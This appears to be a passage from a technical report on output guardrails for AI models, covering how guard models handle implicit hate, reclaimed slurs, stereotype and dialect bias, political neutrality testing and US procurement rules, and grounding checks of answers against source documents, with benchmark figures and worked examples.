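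A guard model may reliably detect weapon-making instructions and still allow "only an idiot loses a receipt". That sentence should be allowed under Llama Guard 3's categories, because it demeans the customer without referring to race, religion or any other protected characteristic. ShieldGemma's separate harassment policy fits better, and a developer could write a rule against such insults for gpt-oss-safeguard.

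A shop choosing among these methods would learn more by testing them on a few hundred of its own model's answers than from a public benchmark score, which isn't enough to decide. The test answers would include rude ones, blunt but acceptable ones, and ones that quote angry customers.

### Hostility without hostile words

A text can attack a group without using offensive words. Suppose a post says that groups which raise crime harm the community, and that a certain minority has raised crime in the town. The post leads the reader toward the conclusion that the minority should be expelled, without ever saying so.

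Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested whether moderation models detect such arguments in *SoftHateBench*. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and used a language model to extract the hostile conclusion of each. A search program then worked backward from that conclusion to two reasonable-sounding statements that imply it: a widely shared belief and a claim about the group. To make the hostility harder to see, one further version replaced the group's name with a coded reference, and another rewrote the argument as a social media post with disclaimers and hints.

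Twelve models then judged all four versions. The table shows the percentage that some of them recognized as hateful.

| Model | Original post | Reasoned argument | Coded group name | Disclaimers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
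| Average of all 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

These are the smaller versions of the guard models, and larger ones might do better. GPT-5 mini, a general model with a moderation prompt, scored highest on the hardest version but missed half of it. Qwen3Guard was the exception to the downward trend, because coded names made it more likely to flag a text.

Some of the misses may be reasonable. When three trained annotators checked 500 of the arguments, a majority could infer the hostile message in 85% of the plain versions but only 64% of the hardest ones. A checker that always agreed with the annotators would therefore score about 64% on the hardest version, still far above the models' 21%.

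The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Every scored text was meant to be hateful, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A guardrail has to distinguish hateful arguments from legitimate ones about crime or immigration. The models did worst on politics and social class, where hostile arguments most resemble ordinary debate.

Su and colleagues argue that the models fail because they don't work out the unstated step in the argument. When the researchers supplied that step, the detection rate of one small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 23.0% to 92.4% on the hardest version. But the supplied step is an openly hostile sentence such as "this group harms our community", so the experiment may mostly confirm that models recognize open hostility, without showing that they could find the step themselves.

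Developers can train models to detect toxic language. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Latent Hatred, a collection of 22,056 tweets, of which 6,346 contain implicit hate. Each of those 6,346 comes with a sentence stating what the tweet implies, so a model can learn to state the implication before judging the tweet. Another collection, ToxiGen, has roughly 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless.

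*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial services with more than five million queries and found that all five also missed too much implicit hate, which uses coded language and doesn't name the group. The problem was worst for hate against LGBTQIA+ people. The services often treated group names as a sign of hate, which makes the filter itself biased.

### Quoted and reclaimed words

The same audit found the opposite error in counterspeech, which often repeats hateful words to oppose them. An assistant may also have to repeat offensive words when it quotes the history teacher's propaganda poster, translates an abusive message or summarizes a customer's complaint about a racist remark. A classifier that receives only the answer may lack the context to distinguish these uses from abuse. A guard model that also receives the question has better evidence, such as the teacher's request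 to know what the poster said.

A developer could also have the assistant mark its quotations and apply a looser rule to them. The developer would then need to check that each quotation appears in the user's message or a source document. Otherwise, a user could get the assistant to write new abuse by asking for it in quotation marks.

Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same sentence can be affectionate from one speaker and abusive from another. Members of a group sometimes use a slur against them as a term of pride or friendship. Chance and Chang tested eight current models and Perspective on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, assuming its author was also a member. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed use.

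The models did little better than random guessing. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than random and 1 when it is perfect. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, and Llama Guard 3 gave largely the same hazard categories to reclaimed and hostile posts.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models. The annotators judged the posts assuming that the author belonged to the community, but WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 were not built to make that kind of judgment. WildGuard's developers also designed it for conversations with an assistant, but the researchers gave it isolated posts.

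Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but it didn't get better at distinguishing reclaimed from hostile use. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for hostile ones, so the new sentence worked much like a higher threshold and increased the risk of missing real abuse. A developer who adds an exception to a policy should therefore retest the model on texts the policy should still forbid.

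Reclaimed slurs matter less for a shop's assistant than for a social network. A chatbot doesn't belong to the communities that reclaim slurs, so a shop loses little by forbidding it to use them in its own voice. The rule causes more trouble when an assistant helps a user edit a memoir, write dialogue or summarize posts, because it is then working with someone else's words.

### When human labelers disagree

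Every score in this section treats one label per text as correct, although people often disagree about toxicity. If three of five people call an answer toxic, a majority vote records it as toxic, just as it would if all five had agreed. A classifier trained on such labels gets no information about which cases were close. A guard model that passes the answer is marked wrong, even though two of the five people didn't call it toxic either.

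Instructions to labelers cause some of the disagreement. Jigsaw told Perspective's users that a toxic comment was both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its labelers could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. A rude comment that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore be labeled toxic in the training data without meeting the published definition.

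Labelers would still sometimes disagree even with better instructions, because their backgrounds and beliefs also affect their judgments. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a toxicity score reflect how many people would object, rather than how confident the model is. A developer could train a classifier on the share of labelers who objected, so that the target is 0.6 for the three-to-two answer and 1 for an answer that every labeler objected to. The shop could then block answers that nearly everyone finds insulting, and send the close cases to a person or ask the model to reword them.

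That share still depends on whom the developer asks. Chance and Chang used labelers from the communities concerned, because outsiders may not recognize friendly uses of a slur. Similarly, a shop has to choose whether its staff or its customers should judge if a remark about a lost receipt is an insult.

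## Can a filter detect bias?

A filter can detect a stereotype in a single answer, but it can't detect unequal treatment, which appears only across many answers. Most guardrails address only the first problem because, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* notes, they largely treat safety as a property of individual outputs. Demographic parity, the simplest definition of fairness between groups in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), requires every group to receive positive outcomes, such as job offers, at the same rate, which can be measured only across many answers.

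### Stereotypes in a single answer

The usual detector is a classifier that learns from labeled examples of stereotypes. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined twelve public collections into 46,781 English texts to compare such classifiers with other models. Some of the texts contain stereotypes, others link gender with occupations or express hate, and about 30% are harmless. Each model had to classify texts as biased or not, and identify which of nine demographic categories the bias targeted, such as race, religion or disability.

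Llama Guard 3 was good at recognizing hate but not stereotypes. With ten worked examples in its prompt, it had an F1 of 90.1 on HateXplain, a collection of hateful posts, but only 35.9 on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes. On BEC-Pro, whose sentences link gender with occupations, it scored 0. Its hate category covers text that demeans people, and a sentence that assumes a nurse is a woman doesn't openly demean anyone.

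A much smaller model, DeBERTa, did better after training on the same twelve collections. The table covers all the test texts.

| Detector | F1 | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 75.2 | 18.6% | 35.9% | 371 ms |
| Llama 3.1, 70B, with a written policy | 88.8 | 55.7% | 4.6% | 591 ms |
| DeBERTa, trained on stereotypes | 93.8 | 22.5% | 4.7% | 102 ms |

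The F1 scores make the detectors look better than they are because most of the texts are biased. A detector that flagged every text would score about 82, and the large Llama model, which flagged more than half of the harmless texts, scored only 7 points higher. DeBERTa also had an advantage because its training and test texts came from the same collections, and a shop's answers would be less similar to its training texts. But many of the harmless texts mention a group, which makes them harder to judge than an answer about kettles, so the false alarm rate on ordinary answers might be lower.

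DeBERTa's miss rate was also up to 28 points higher for texts that attacked people for both their gender and their sexual orientation than for texts that attacked them for only one.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a detector that first selects sentences referring to a social group. A language model then marks features of the wording that tend to convey stereotypes, and a simple formula turns those features into a score for the strength of the stereotype. A developer can therefore see what produced the score. But this detector would skip the assistant's offer to give a woman "a simpler version" of the kettle's manual, because the offer doesn't mention any group. Even a checker that was given the customer's gender couldn't determine whether the assistant would have made a man the same offer.

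With error rates like these, warning the user may be better than blocking the output. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a tool for writing fictional personas that runs a stereotype classifier on every output. The tool labels suspect sentences, shows the classifier's confidence and explains the label, but leaves the decision to the user.

### The swap test

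Developers often call counterfactual evaluation a swap test, because they send the same request twice and swap only the name or group.

Suppose a tester sends a careers assistant 1,000 different requests for advice on whether to apply for a promotion, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. A judge who can't see the names then marks each reply as encouraging or not. The requests with men's names get 820 encouraging replies (82%), and those with women's names get 760 (76%).

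The gap of 6 percentage points could be random. The standard error shows how much random variation to expect in the gap:

standard error = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

The gap is therefore about 3.3 standard errors. If the assistant treated both groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about one such test in 1,000. With only 100 requests per group, the same 6-point gap would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

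Replies can be biased as a set even if each one is reasonable on its own. The women received 240 replies that were not encouraging and the men received 180, and every one of them might be sensible advice to someone with little experience. The totals show that the women received 60 more, but the text of their 240 replies doesn't show which ones the name affected.

The quality of the test depends on the names swapped. A name can also suggest age, class or religion, so the tester should use many names for each group. The tester also has to choose what to measure, because an assistant could encourage men and women equally often and still give one group shorter answers.

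*Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) used this design in a real audit, asking four models to judge whether city scenes were safe and changing only the persona in the prompt. Compared with a neutral prompt, a Black persona raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 10.4 percentage points in GPT-5.1, 21.7 in LLaVA and 22.4 in Qwen. A Native American persona raised it by anywhere from 6.4 points in GPT-5.1 to 38.0 in LLaVA. A white persona changed it by only about −2 to +3 points.

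The researchers concluded that the models associate Black and Native American identities with insecurity. The result could also mean that the models were predicting how safe people from these groups would feel, which is a more innocent explanation. A swap test can show that identity changed the verdict, but other evidence is needed to explain why or to decide which verdict was right.

Other researchers swap the dialect instead of the name. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), models used words like "lazy" more often to describe texts in African American English than texts in standard English. They also suggested different jobs, such as musician or construction worker rather than teacher or journalist. A filter might catch "lazy", but "musician" is harmless by itself and suggests bias only when compared with the jobs suggested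 for standard English. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), questions in African American English received explanations in simpler language. These would also pass any toxicity or stereotype check, because the difference shows only when the explanations for both dialects are compared.

Speech gives testers more features to vary. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) produced 48 spoken versions of each prompt, varying the speaker's gender, accent and emotion, and compared the models' answers. They used Detoxify to score the answers for toxicity, which is convenient, but if a scorer is biased, auditors can mistake its bias for the model's.

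### When the guardrail is biased

Researchers found biases in toxicity classifiers well before chatbots became common. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the early evidence in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers can treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity because abusive training examples mention some groups so often. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the bias came from human labelers, who marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when they knew the likely dialect. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity service scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists because it classified playful rudeness as hostility.

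Newer guard models still make these mistakes, though some make fewer. HateCheck, a test published in 2021, includes harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. Some only mention a group, some quote hate speech to oppose it, and some use a reclaimed slur. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems on 973 of these sentences in English, and on hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or open insults.

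| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard is clearly better than the word list, but it still flags one harmless sentence in four. PolyGuard misses almost no hate but flags most of the harmless sentences, partly because of its threshold. Given one hateful and one harmless sentence, PolyGuard scores the hateful one higher 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the larger Qwen3Guard, so a higher threshold would give it fewer false alarms.

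Progress on reclaimed slurs has been slow. HateCheck tested four systems in 2021, and they wrongly flagged between 60% and 82% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The small Qwen3Guard, from 2025, flagged 52%. Chance and Chang found that the errors don't affect all communities equally. On the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, nearly every system they tested agreed with community members no better than random guessing. Agreement was highest for a slur whose reclaimed use is also common among dominant groups.

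The HateCheck results call for some caution. Sabadin and colleagues entered the sentences as users' requests, whereas an output guardrail judges answers, and the developers didn't design the guard models to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have roles at a company that develops a competing approach. But they used public tests and openly available models, so others can check the figures.

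*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used what amounts to a swap test to check filters for dialect bias. GPT-5.4 rewrote 4,616 image requests in five English dialects, and the study compared how three text filters treated the versions. One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English.

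OpenAI's moderation service erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of the toxic requests in standard English but 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Speakers of a dialect can therefore face more false alarms from one filter and get less protection from another. To check that the filters weren't just reacting to unusual spelling, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard versions until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typing errors did not produce the same effect.

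Changing a filter's threshold doesn't always remove its bias. In *How AI Fails* (2025), toxic-bert, a classifier from Detoxify's developers, penalized African American English at every threshold. Tone checks may be biased too. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English, according to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025).

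Most assistants answer in standard English, so dialect errors matter mainly when a user asks for dialogue or help with a memoir, or when the guardrail checks the user's message along with the answer. Errors about group names affect far more answers. The five commercial services tested in *Lost in Moderation* flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. If a guardrail meant to prevent bias blocks a harmless answer about Jewish holidays, the people who ask about them get worse service than other users.

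Filters can also affect what a model learns. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Models therefore have few ordinary examples of the dialect to learn from.

More balanced training can help. When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on equal amounts of text from each dialect, the dialect gap disappeared. But fixing one kind of error can worsen another. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested classifiers by swapping group names in short phrases such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]". Training on swapped examples made the classifiers treat groups more evenly in harmless phrases but less evenly in toxic ones. Developers can run the same check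 on their own guardrail by swapping the groups in a few hundred harmless and forbidden answers and counting the flags for each group.

### Political slant

An assistant can also show political slant in a single answer, by stating an opinion, or across many answers, by helping one side more willingly than the other.

OpenAI's test judges one answer at a time. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

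- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing a political question without good reason

Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5's were about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

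OpenAI wrote the questions and the grading rules, and one of the tested models graded the answers, so these scores are not independent evidence of neutrality. The method would still suit an output guardrail, because a judge model can detect when a single answer expresses a political opinion or echoes the user's anger.

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test is closer to a swap test. It asks a model to do the same task from opposing political positions, such as writing an essay for each side of a debate, and compares the two answers. The set covers 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reused it. The result still depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer sounded helpful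 but didn't do what the user had asked.

Other methods give different results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Rozado gave eleven political questionnaires to 24 models, and most scored left of center. It objects that such questionnaires are designed for people, not for models doing practical work. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models summarized news reports on 1,018 political events. The summaries were mostly neutral, with Gemini leaning right and GPT slightly left. Research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models seem more neutral to users.

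These findings can all be true, because a model may lean left on a questionnaire and still summarize the news fairly. A developer whose assistant summarizes documents should therefore test its summaries for bias rather than its answers to a political questionnaire.

### Who decides what is neutral?

In the United States, the question now affects government contracts. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the White House budget director's memorandum on applying the order, requires agencies to put both principles into new contracts and give staff a way to report violations. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, documentation about the model, resources for users and a way to give feedback.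 If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies may also request the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and details of the outputs that safety filters restrict, which lets them review a vendor's guardrails as well as its model. The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, but a paired test measures differences in answers and can't show whether anyone intended them.

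The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has proposed a stricter contract clause. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that contractors may not program AI systems to favor, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft called for "commercial efforts" to comply, but the June version dropped this qualification, so contractors would have to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause was still a proposal in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) gave contractors' views on it.

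Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that critics and politicians of both parties have demanded proof that models are unbiased. They disagree about what would count as proof. The Trump administration sees an instruction to promote diversity as adding a bias, while supporters of the instruction would say it corrects a bias the model learned from its training data. EPIC, a privacy organization, and its coalition partners want the government to drop its neutrality requirement. They call it technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse, and warn that undefined standards could make models less accurate.

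The warning about accuracy is plausible where a political dispute concerns facts. If one party denies a well-established finding, an answer that gives both views equal weight is misleading, but an accurate answer looks slanted to that party's supporters. Accuracy is also hard to separate from bias in the news summaries. For all four models, the summaries that scored higher on quality were closer to left-leaning coverage. This could be because that coverage was more informative or because the quality measure favored its style.

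A shop can avoid most of this by forbidding its assistant to discuss politics, and a guardrail can enforce that rule by checking each answer on its own. A news service or a government agency can't ban the subject, so it has to state which questions it treats as fact and which as opinion before anyone can test whether its assistant is neutral.

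## How is an answer checked against source documents?

Many assistants answer from documents instead of relying on what the model learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the passages most closely related to the user's question, and the application puts them in the prompt with an instruction to answer from them. A hotel can then change what its assistant tells guests by editing a web page, without retraining the model.

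Models still add claims that the passages don't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, which tests how models summarize documents. The latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, while the older GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that Vectara uses its own detection model to find the errors, so the rates include that model's mistakes.

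### From answer to verdict

Suppose that, according to a hotel's web page, guests can cancel free of charge until 6 p.m. two days before arrival, after which the hotel charges them for one night. A guest due to arrive on Friday asks about canceling, and the assistant replies: "You can cancel free of charge until 6 p.m. on Wednesday. After that, we charge half of the first night. Refunds reach your card within five working days."

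*RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system for writing long documents that checks each section in five steps, which would work for the hotel's reply too:

1. A language model removes sentences that assert nothing and splits the rest into separate claims. It also replaces words that depend on an earlier sentence, so "after that" becomes "after 6 p.m. on Wednesday".
2. A search program finds the five passages closest in meaning to each claim.
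3. A smaller model tests entailment, which means that the claim must be true if the passages are. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total to get the section's coverage.
5. If coverage is at least 0.8, the program accepts the section. Otherwise it turns the failed claims into new searches, and a model rewrites the section using whatever they find. The program allows up to three rounds.

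The hotel's reply has a coverage of one third, so it would fail.

| Claim | What the page has | Verdict | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation until 6 p.m. on Wednesday | 6 p.m. two days before arrival | Supported | Release |
| Half of the first night after that | The whole first night | Contradicted | Correct or block |
| Refunds within five working days | Nothing about refund times | Unsupported | Search again, then remove or label |

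If the page is right, the contradicted claim is wrong and the page gives the correct charge. The application can use that charge to replace "half of the first night", or have the model rewrite the sentence. The page has no correction for the refund time, which may well be true. A second search might find the time on the hotel's payments page. If not, the application can delete the sentence or tell the guest that it couldn't confirm the time. Blocking the whole reply would also withhold the correct deadline, which the guest needs.

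A claim that the source documents don't support can still be serious, like the login rule that Cursor's chatbot invented. A warning label may be enough for an unsupported claim about how long a refund takes, but not for one about a rule that could make customers cancel.

Coverage is a risky measure for short replies, because a reply with nine supported claims and a wrong price would score 0.9 and pass. Coverage also depends on how the model splits the reply into claims. Splitting the cancellation deadline into three claims (that canceling is free, the day and the hour) would raise coverage from 33% to 60% without changing the reply. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a stricter rule, instructing a judge model to reject a claim if a passage contradicts any part of it and to accept it only if the passages establish all of it. A figure for another year doesn't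 refute a claim about this year, so last year's breakfast price would leave a claim about this year's price unresolved.

### One score for the whole answer

Amazon's contextual grounding check scores the whole response instead of splitting it into claims. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the application sends the source, the user's question and the response, and receives two scores. The grounding score measures whether the response follows from the source, and the relevance score measures whether it answers the question. If the user asks for Japan's capital, "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, while "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score, even though it is true and in the source.

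The developer sets a threshold for each score, from 0 to 0.99. If both thresholds are 0.7, the guardrail blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either. The developer can also have the guardrail report the scores without blocking anything. The source can be up to 100,000 characters long, and the response can be up to 5,000.

Another of AWS's examples shows why matching numbers isn't enough. A bank's page lists a charge of 23.99% for late credit card payments, and the assistant gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. The number is on the page but applies to a different fee, so the response is ungrounded.

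The check comes in two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so it could mark down the hotel's reply for working out that the deadline is Wednesday. Standard is meant to handle reasoning and conversation, and AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7. The same response can score differently in the two versions, so a developer who switches has to test the thresholds again.

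This design is easy to set up, but a single grounding score doesn't distinguish the hotel's wrong charge from its unconfirmed refund time, or show which sentence to remove.

### A small verifier for each claim

A claim-level verifier is a model that takes a document and one claim, and predicts whether the document supports the claim. FaithLens, a verifier with 8 billion parameters, also generates an explanation for its prediction.

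Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained FaithLens on public examples with known labels. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote reasoning, an explanation and a label for each example. The researchers kept an example only if it passed three tests: DeepSeek's label was right, the explanation made the smaller model more confident in the right label, and the example helped that model with a varied set of other claims. This filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. In a second stage, FaithLens received one reward for a correct label and another if its explanation led a weaker model to that label.

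FaithLens had an average F1 of 86.4 on 12 test sets, about the same as GPT-5.2 (86.1) and higher than MiniCheck (80.7), an older verifier with 7 billion parameters. Checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Like most verifiers, though, FaithLens has only two labels. It would label both of the hotel's bad claims hallucinated, and the application would have to use the explanations to tell them apart.

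Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained an even smaller verifier, with 1 billion parameters, to write a short rationale before its verdict. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of human-labeled claims. The benchmark's usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50, MiniCheck scored 77.4 and ThinknCheck scored 78.1.

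Without the rationale, ThinknCheck's score fell to 57.5, but the drop may overstate the value of reasoning. This version scored 21.7 on a set of scientific claims, far worse than guessing, which suggests that it had another fault. MiniCheck produces no rationale and scores almost as well as ThinknCheck, though MiniCheck is seven times as large.

ThinknCheck and MiniCheck can't do arithmetic reliably. On claims based on school math problems, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time and MiniCheck 51.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Extra training on math and science raised ThinknCheck to 61.0%. A hotel whose assistant calculates refunds should check the calculations with ordinary code, or with rules translated into formal logic.

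Splitting claims into smaller facts makes little difference if the claims are already short. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the test claims, no model's average moved by more than half a point. Splitting matters more for longer texts. Hobbs and Hinson's system, GauntletScore, checks the parts of a claim separately and caught 33 of 57 unsupported news summaries. One of the models it uses caught only 21 when judging each summary as a whole. Many of the unsupported summaries were accurate except for one detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

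### Marking the unsupported words

A span detector marks the particular words in an answer that the source doesn't support. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, built one called HaluGate from three small models:

- The gate classifies the user's request before the main model answers. "When was Einstein born?" needs a fact check, but "Write a poem about autumn" doesn't. If no check is needed, the other two models don't run.
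- The detector processes the source, the question and the answer together and scores each token of the answer. It joins neighboring tokens that score above a threshold, normally 0.8, into a span.
- The explainer tests each span for entailment. It drops spans that the source supports, gives contradictions a severity of 4 and gives merely unsupported spans a severity of 2.

In the hotel's reply, the detector should mark "half of the first night" and "within five working days". The explainer should then label the charge as contradicted and the refund time as unsupported. Developers can set HaluGate to block the answer, add a visible warning, attach a hidden label for other software to act on, or only log the result.

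The gate saves time when many requests are not factual. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, report that 40% to 60% of requests skip the check, although vLLM's earlier post put the share of non-factual requests at about 35%. They give a formula for the average cost of a request:

cost = gate + p × (detector + k × explainer)

Here p is the share of requests that need a check and k is the average number of flagged spans per checked answer. With vLLM, the median times are 12 milliseconds for the gate, 45 for the detector and 18 for the explainer. If p is 0.5 and k is 1, the average is 12 + 0.5 × (45 + 18), or about 44 milliseconds, compared with 63 without the gate. But a hotel's guests mostly ask factual questions. If p were 0.95, the average with the gate would be about 72 milliseconds, so the gate would slow responses unless it could run at the same time as other checks.

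The gate classified 96.4% of its validation examples correctly, but it uses only the request to classify them. If a guest asks for a cheerful message to their parents about the booking, the gate could classify the request as creative writing, and a wrong cancellation deadline in the message would go unchecked.

The detector is the weakest part. On its own it has an F1 of 59, and vLLM says that it misses nearly half of all hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The explainer can remove false alarms, but it can't recover errors that the detector never flagged. vLLM tried using one model to both find and classify errors, but that model had an F1 of only 21.7.

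HaluGate can check an answer against retrieved documents, database results and other tool output. When it has no source, it can only mark a factual answer as unverified, whereas some other methods look for signs of error inside the model.

### How accurate are grounding checks?

In November 2026, the best published systems scored about 79.5 on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. The top five single models scored within a point of each other. GauntletScore scored 79.51. It used up to three models from different providers and counted a contradiction only if two of them agreed. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they fixed its design before running the test and published the system's verdict on all 29,320 claims, so others can check the score.

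The average hides large differences between kinds of text, as GauntletScore's results show.

| Type of text | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 89.9% | 88.7% |
| Retrieval-augmented output (RAGTruth) | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| Claims with Wikipedia citations (WiCE) | 71.2% | 92.7% |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 95.0% | 57.9% |
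| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Average of all 11 sets | 81.9% | 77.2% |

RAGTruth is the closest of these datasets to a hotel's assistant. GauntletScore's result on it looks good, but about two out of three of its flags were wrong, because only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught about 1,150 of those and also rejected about 2,280 supported claims.

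A false alarm also becomes more likely as an answer contains more claims. If a checker accepts 81.9% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will accept all the claims in a fully supported three-claim answer only 55% of the time (0.819³). A hotel that blocked every reply with a flagged claim would block nearly half of its fully supported three-claim replies. This is a good reason to try a new search or a rewrite before blocking.

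Checkers with the same overall accuracy can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Astra scored 73.8 and Jev 73.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about 5 cents per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. But a guardrail's main job is to stop unsupported claims, and Jev accepted 23.2% of them, compared with Astra's 14.1%.

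Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending Astra only the claims on which Jev's confidence was low. This cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no measurable loss of accuracy, but the combination still accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims. Sending Astra the same number of randomly chosen claims gave about the same accuracy, so Jev's confidence was little help in choosing them.

GPT-5.2's score of 86.1 in Si and colleagues' test can't be compared directly with the newer Astra's score, because the two studies used different measures and Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the data. Earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Some of the apparent errors that keep the best systems near 80 may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

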